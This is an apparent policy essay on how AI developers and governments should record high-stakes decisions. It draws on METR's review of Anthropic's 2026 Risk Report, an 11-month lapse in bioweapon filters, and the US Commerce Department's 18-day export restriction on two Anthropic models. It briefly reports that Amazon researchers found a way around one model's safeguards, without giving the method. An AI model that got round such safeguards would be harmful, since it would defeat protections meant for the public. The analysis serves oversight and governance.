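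Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

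The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but ruled out a possibility that the private version left open. Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A public summary therefore has to include both the conclusion and its uncertainty, particularly when the estimate is close to a threshold that has consequences.

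METR published this review on 5 November with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In the assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

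Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe in public, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR reported, without endorsing it, Anthropic's explanation that the confidential details could help other companies develop AI faster. The explanation is credible, because publishing a faster way to train models could worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is the real one. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

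The arrangement was still useful because METR could publish its main conclusions and identify where the missing evidence mattered. On 10 November, less than three months after the public version of the "not yet" conclusion appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Who should review the record

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. These are sensible requirements, but a reviewer's independence also depends on the terms of the work, which have varied even between METR and Anthropic:

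- For the evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit METR's text before METR signed it off.
- For the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions.
- For the two reviews published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.
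- Under an arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gives up its veto. Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

The October terms are the best of these for outside readers, and a record should state which terms applied. It should also mention conflicts of interest and abandoned checks. METR disclosed that one member of its November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but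 it noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A reviewer appointed by a regulator would be less exposed to that pressure.

Anthropic's August report contains a review by Claude. That review can't count as independent because Claude is the product under assessment, though a model may be good at spotting gaps in an argument.

The reviewer should give one verdict on the conclusion and another on the evidence. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had given only an overall verdict, it would have had to either approve weak reasoning or reject a conclusion that was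 probably right.

A small developer can't expect eleven weeks of METR's time, but it could ask a university group or security firm to read the full record, repeat one important test and sign the result.

### When to reopen a decision

An expiry date catches slow changes that nobody notices. Triggers deal with sudden ones.

| Event | What to check again | What to do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
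| New tools around the model | Dangerous capabilities, with the tools connected | Keep the tools switched off |
| Fine-tuning | Capabilities and refusals of the new version | Hold back the new version |
| Safeguard failure | How long it lasted, what got through, and which earlier decisions relied on the safeguard | Repair it or suspend the affected access |
| Theft of weights | What the thief can do without filters or account checks | Warn the authorities and likely targets |
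| Comparable open model | Whether the restrictions still prevent much harm | Keep them until the comparison is complete |

The Code of Practice also lists further training and new tools as possible reasons to update a Model Report, and generally calls for an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models. A worrying test result can prompt an update too. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

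The release of a comparable open model and the theft of the weights can justify different changes to access. The open model may justify looser access for everyone. Theft also makes the restrictions less useful, but only the thief has the weights at first, so defenders may need broader access quickly while the general public does not.

A trigger works only if someone is watching for it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 11 months on one route into its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap affected 133 million exchanges with contractors and led Anthropic to revise its February verdict. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and even the revised rating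 for known chemical and biological weapons was no worse than "low".

A simple routine might have caught this. Suppose a company sends a few requests that the filter should block through every route once a week. Eleven months is about 48 weeks, so at an even rate of use a weekly check would have found the gap after fewer than 3 million exchanges:

133 million ÷ 48 ≈ 2.8 million

The record should state who will check for each trigger and how. Listing "safeguard failure" as a trigger would not have been enough to help Anthropic, because the company did not know that the safeguard had failed.

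### Late evidence and moving criteria

Records written after the decision are unreliable because the writer knows what the company did and can select the evidence that fits. METR's May review had a milder version of this problem, because later tests and months of public use had by then produced better evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. That evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic did not have it in February. METR published a review of the original report and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. A developer can likewise leave the first version of its record intact and add later evidence under a separate date.

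Changing the criteria can be legitimate, since early thresholds are often crude. The problem arises when a company changes a threshold just as a model reaches it and doesn't tell anyone. The August *Risk Report* opens with a list of changes to Anthropic's policy, including updated thresholds for automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons, so readers at least know to compare versions. The best protection is to apply both the old and new criteria to the first model after a change. If Pellam raised its threshold from 20% to 40%, Pellam 2 would pass under the new rule and fail under the old one, and the record should contain both results.

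### What a record costs

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Few developers could put in that much work, and most don't need to. Once the tests are complete, a page like Pellam's might take two or three days to write and review. The tests take more work, but a developer needs them to make the decision at all. A university group with a specialised biological tool could write a sentence or two for each field. The work would be hard to justify for an ordinary model that no screening test has flagged.

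Legal exposure is a more serious deterrent. A court or legislature may demand the full record, and a plaintiff would quote the dissent first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A lawyer might reasonably advise a company to write less, but vague documents are also risky. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. If a company made a reasonable mistake, a dated record of its honest reasoning is the natural defence. Lawmakers could reduce the deterrent by limiting how plaintiffs may use recorded dissent, as some countries do to protect aviation safety reports.

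Finally, publishing the record can disclose hazardous detail. When the concern is misuse, results are usually safer to publish than methods. Pellam can reveal that two of 40 fake applicants passed its checks without revealing how they did it. It should be more careful with its list of untested areas, which could suggest targets to attackers. The rule works less well for commercial secrets, because even a single figure for algorithmic progress may help a competitor.

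Governments withhold reasons too. The Commerce Department published no findings when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. In both cases, an official or legislator with the right clearance could read the full record and say publicly whether the summary is fair.

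## How the US government restricted two models in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Officials have published little about their reasons, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaked letters, company statements and anonymous briefings.

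### Executive Order 14409

The case began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the following weeks, Anthropic worked with officials as they drafted an executive order on such models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, which appeared as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has two main parts. The first tells federal agencies to strengthen the defences of their own computer systems, mostly within 30 days. The second sets up a procedure for new models:

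1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
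4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and under section 3(c) nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

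"Covered frontier model" is a narrower category than "dual-use model" because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model qualifies, because the threshold is secret.

### The letters of June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and more than seven weeks before the framework was due. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of those safeguards.

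Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

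The rule was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access.

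OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes the company as saying that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats that clearance as effectively government approval.

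Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he said Anthropic had committed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

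Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, with an additional filter that also blocked harmless requests more often. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access. The government no longer required a licence, but it still influenced who could use Mythos 5.

### The framework and the accord

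The framework under the executive order was ready by its August deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders could not establish, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. There has been no sign of publication since.

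Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported leaked details of the framework, which would exempt cheaper open models. This would spare small developers a review designed for large ones. But an open release can't be undone, so the exemption is safe only if cheaper models stay well behind the frontier, and a model's cost is not a reliable measure of its capability.

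Large companies also seem to know more about the rules than small ones. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely absent from the framework's preview, and a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. A company that has read the rules can plan its launches around requirements that its smaller competitors have to guess.

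A separate, more public arrangement followed on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

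In early December the White House added dates to the accord. By 31 December the six companies are to form safety-monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could improve companies' evidence about their own models, but it does not require the government to explain a restriction.

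### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The second provision works like a catch-all control, so the department did not need to add the models to any control list.

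Lawyers at Mayer Brown found the letter novel in several respects. The department had previously controlled a model's weights or source code, but now seemed to control the model itself. The letter also didn't identify the listed item for which the models were "required", though that link is part of the definition of controlled technology. The regulations list "models" as an example of technology, but they have done so since at least 1996, long before today's language models existed.

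The letter also treated access through an API as an export, although BIS's opinions on cloud services, which were still on its website, suggested otherwise. Tech Policy Press notes that if such access counts as a "deemed export", the rule also covers foreign users inside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

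This looks like the government's weakest point, since a court would have its own earlier opinions to set against it. Congress is also still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think BIS lacks it now.

The geographical scope was also new. The government based a rule covering every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer in Ottawa, on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries. A spy who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American, and the letter did not restrict Americans. This weakens the argument the government could make for the broad rule, which is that spies could easily evade a narrower one by using false names and accounts in third countries.

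The finding of risk is easier to defend. Mayer Brown accept that it has a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. A military intelligence service would want a model that finds unknown software flaws.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation software and has staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to restore its access while it challenged the order. The company said it needed access to prevent the destruction of its business, according to *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority.

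The controls ended a week later. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported, and it is unclear whether the case is still active. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and that a court usually can't rule on an 18-day order before it ends. Unless a court accepts such an argument, the same legal questions will remain unanswered when the next developer receives such a letter.

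### Officials, Anthropic and the security experts

Officials describe an emergency and an uncooperative company. One official told Axios that they had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats a senior White House official's remark that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only as a last resort. By the administration's account, Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. A few hours may have seemed a long time to wait if officials believed that foreign spies could soon use the model against American systems.

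The official account gives three reasons, and each would call for a different remedy. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. To address that risk, the government might have started by restricting accounts linked to those countries. A second reason was the weakness in Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic could repair. That weakness does not obviously explain why Mythos 5 had to be restricted too, since that model had fewer safeguards to begin with and only selected partners could use it.

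The third reason, given by the official who spoke to Axios, was that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. Such a delay makes sense, and the executive order had given agencies until early July to begin the work. But an American criminal could attack unprepared systems as easily as a foreign spy could. In the public parts of his letters lifting the restrictions, Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation and did not say that federal systems were now ready.

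Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence and that the results it was shown were minor. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence because of those results would have achieved very little.

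Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. A method that gets around one safeguard may work for more tasks than its discoverers tried. Officials could reasonably have wanted several days to check whether this one did, but that reason supports a short pause better than an open-ended ban. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A published report from CAISI would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary of what its researchers thought.

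Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process, but that a weakness of this kind did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all frontier model launches, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around.

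Security experts objected for a different reason. An open letter to Lutnick, dated 15 June, initially had 76 signatories, including Alex Stamos, Katie Moussouris and Paul Vixie, according to TechCrunch's *Disarming the Defenders*. They told him that he had "taken the best models away from the defenders" while doing nothing to slow attackers. The signatories know from their daily work how losing a tool affects defenders, so their letter is good evidence of the harm the order did. They had not seen the government's evidence, so they were less able to judge the danger.

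### What the public record contains

A week after the first letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to explain the restriction. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains 12 questions, several of which match the fields of a sound decision record. They asked what evidence supported the finding of risk, who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same capability, and what would end the restriction. They requested answers by 26 June. The department does not appear to have replied in public.

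The table compares what is known about the decision with what a complete record would contain.

| Field | Public | May exist in secret | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The legal test: an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence | A draft of the NSA's cyber threshold, which was not due until August | How capable a model, or how weak a safeguard, has to be to meet the test |
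| Evidence | Anthropic's account of Amazon's report and of its own tests | The report itself; government tests; intelligence about foreign interest in the models | Who assessed the evidence, and whether they tested rival models in the same way |
| Alternatives | Officials' claim that they first asked for a pause | Notes of those conversations | Whether anyone considered an order limited to certain countries, tasks or accounts |
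| Conditions | Three general commitments, and the power to reimpose controls | The full list of approved organisations; detailed protocols | What would count as breaking a commitment |
| Expiry | None: "until further notice" | An internal review date | What result would have ended the controls if talks had failed |
| Appeal | Anthropic could apply for a licence or go to court | Any private offer to reconsider | How long a licence would take, and who could overrule the finding |

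The record is strongest on who made the decision and what it was. Lutnick signed the letters, named the models and cited his legal authority. His letters are more specific on those points than many company announcements that credit "leadership" with a release. The record is very weak on criteria and evidence, so a developer reading it could not tell whether its own model was likely to be restricted too.

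National security explains some of the gaps. Details of how to defeat a safeguard should stay secret until the developer fixes it, and intelligence about foreign spies may have to stay secret for decades. But the need for secrecy is a poor reason to set no expiry date or to leave out what would end the restriction. The House members offered to meet in a classified setting, so they were not asking the department to publish its sources.

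Officials could have avoided most of the confusion, without helping an attacker, by publishing a one-page notice. They could have named the type of capability that worried them and said whether other models on the market had it. They could also have explained why a narrower order would not work, set a review date and named an official to whom Anthropic could appeal. The notice could have come a few days after the letter, and it would not have been an unusual burden, since BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register.

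The missing comparison with rival models matters most. If the government had tested other models and found them equally capable, it would have had to restrict them all or explain why it treated them differently. Without such tests, it is hard to rule out that officials singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use, though there is no public proof of that motive. A dated record made before the decision would have been the government's best defence against this suspicion.

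### Is this a licensing system?

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Conner makes the same claim in Lawfare, so the two pieces should not count as independent support. The Center for American Progress article says that experts across the political spectrum share this view.

Licensing normally requires a developer to ask permission before acting, allows an official to refuse, and penalizes acting without permission. The three government actions of 2026 look quite different when judged by these criteria.

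| | Framework under the order | Letters to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer ask? | No | Yes, for any foreign user | No known duty |
| Can an official refuse? | No such power stated | Yes | Officials made a request, and OpenAI agreed |
| Is there a penalty? | None stated | Criminal and civil | None known |
| Is the standard public? | No, it is classified | Only the general legal test | No |

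The letters to Anthropic imposed an export licence requirement on two models. On the public evidence, the GPT-5.6 preview involved no licence requirement. The argument for a wider system is that a company that has seen a competitor lose a product in 90 minutes may treat a government request almost as an order. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best models were offline, and described the limited preview as the strongest path to broader availability.

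The critics' argument is persuasive about June, but two cases in one month are weak evidence of a system. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate, such as concern about cyberattacks or a wish to influence the framework. Better evidence would come from a developer that declined to take part. If it released a covered model without asking and faced no consequences, the framework would deserve to be called voluntary, while another is-informed letter would show that the critics were right.

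The Center for American Progress also calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). This fairly describes the change in policy, since the government imposed mandatory licensing on one company ten days after disclaiming it, but it overstates the conflict with the order's text. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which the order does not restrict. Anthropic also could not have sued to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

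Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permitting process for models without invoking a statute or asking Congress for a new one, and predicts that the courts would immediately block an attempt that lacked plausible legal backing. The events of June suggest that the courts are a slower safeguard than it predicts. The Commerce Department invoked a statute on contested grounds and achieved what it wanted before a judge had to rule on them.

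Supporters of the government's approach argue that Congress has not passed a law for dangerous models, and that a model could attack critical systems before it does. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and judicial review. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about procedure, and much less about whether the government should ever be able to act.

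A process without published rules also creates problems abroad. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to build its own systems. RANE warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs. If foreign customers move to models that the US government cannot inspect or restrict, export controls will be less effective.

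### Proposed repairs

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has the most detailed plan for emergency orders. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model already in use, including which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a repairable flaw must be to count as an emergency, the notice period and how to appeal. Before suspending public access, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

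The 48-hour rule would have made the most difference in June. If the 48 hours had run from the letter, the committees would have had the finding by the evening of Sunday 14 June. Instead, four legislators were still asking for the evidence on 18 June. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this restriction directly, because it would have expired on 12 July, 12 days after the controls ended. It might have changed the negotiations, since Anthropic would have known that the government needed new evidence to keep the models offline beyond that date.

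The requirement of "broad, ongoing harm" seems too strict. Nobody has publicly reported any harm from Fable 5 before 12 June, so the government probably could not have acted under this rule. That may have been the right result in June. But if a test showed that a public model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials should not have to wait until someone made one. A finding of serious and imminent risk, based on evidence that the committees can examine, would be a better standard.

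The Atlantic Council also proposes separating testing from enforcement. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The idea is sound because CAISI employs people who test models and BIS mostly does not. If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's views is accurate, CAISI might not have made such a finding in June. But both belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted a restriction would also oversee the people whose finding he needed. CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, which would make it harder for its staff to resist pressure.

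The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the executive order's procedure. Under the order, the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold and then decides which models meet it. No outside body checks these decisions for mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models for the government. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

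These centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government, since the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Anthropic, which is in litigation with the department, might not consider them neutral. They would still be better than no outside check, particularly if they could record a disagreement with the NSA that Congress would see. An extra assessor would also use part of the 30 days of early access, so it would have to start work while the developer was still training the model.

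The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would be cheap and would solve a problem with the current approach. In June, officials chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, and a small water company that wasn't on the list had no way to find out why. The Center for American Progress describes how an administration could also secretly give its own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the opposition. Published criteria would not prevent such favouritism, but would make it much easier to detect.

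The main objection to publishing capability thresholds is that an adversary could learn what the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Like any proxy, this screen would miss some dangerous models, but the government could still use the classified tests on models suspected for other reasons.

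Some repairs do not need Congress. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category in its control list, to control models that exceed stated technical limits. The control would apply to every developer with such a model. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for weaknesses in safeguards. It would score each weakness on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June report would have scored very low on the first measure. Such a scale would help officials tell minor weaknesses from urgent ones, provided that someone other than the affected developer does the scoring.

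The case for legislation is that one administration can drop rules that another adopted. In late summer, the Center for American Progress called the recently introduced FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Tech Policy Press describes two more bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. None of the four appears to have become law. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

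As described, the last two bills would mainly give the government and the public more information about developers. But in June the missing information was about the government, which published almost nothing about its decision, while Anthropic published a detailed account of its safeguards. A short law requiring a written finding, a review date and a way to appeal would fill that gap, and Congress could pass it without agreeing on how to regulate AI models in general.
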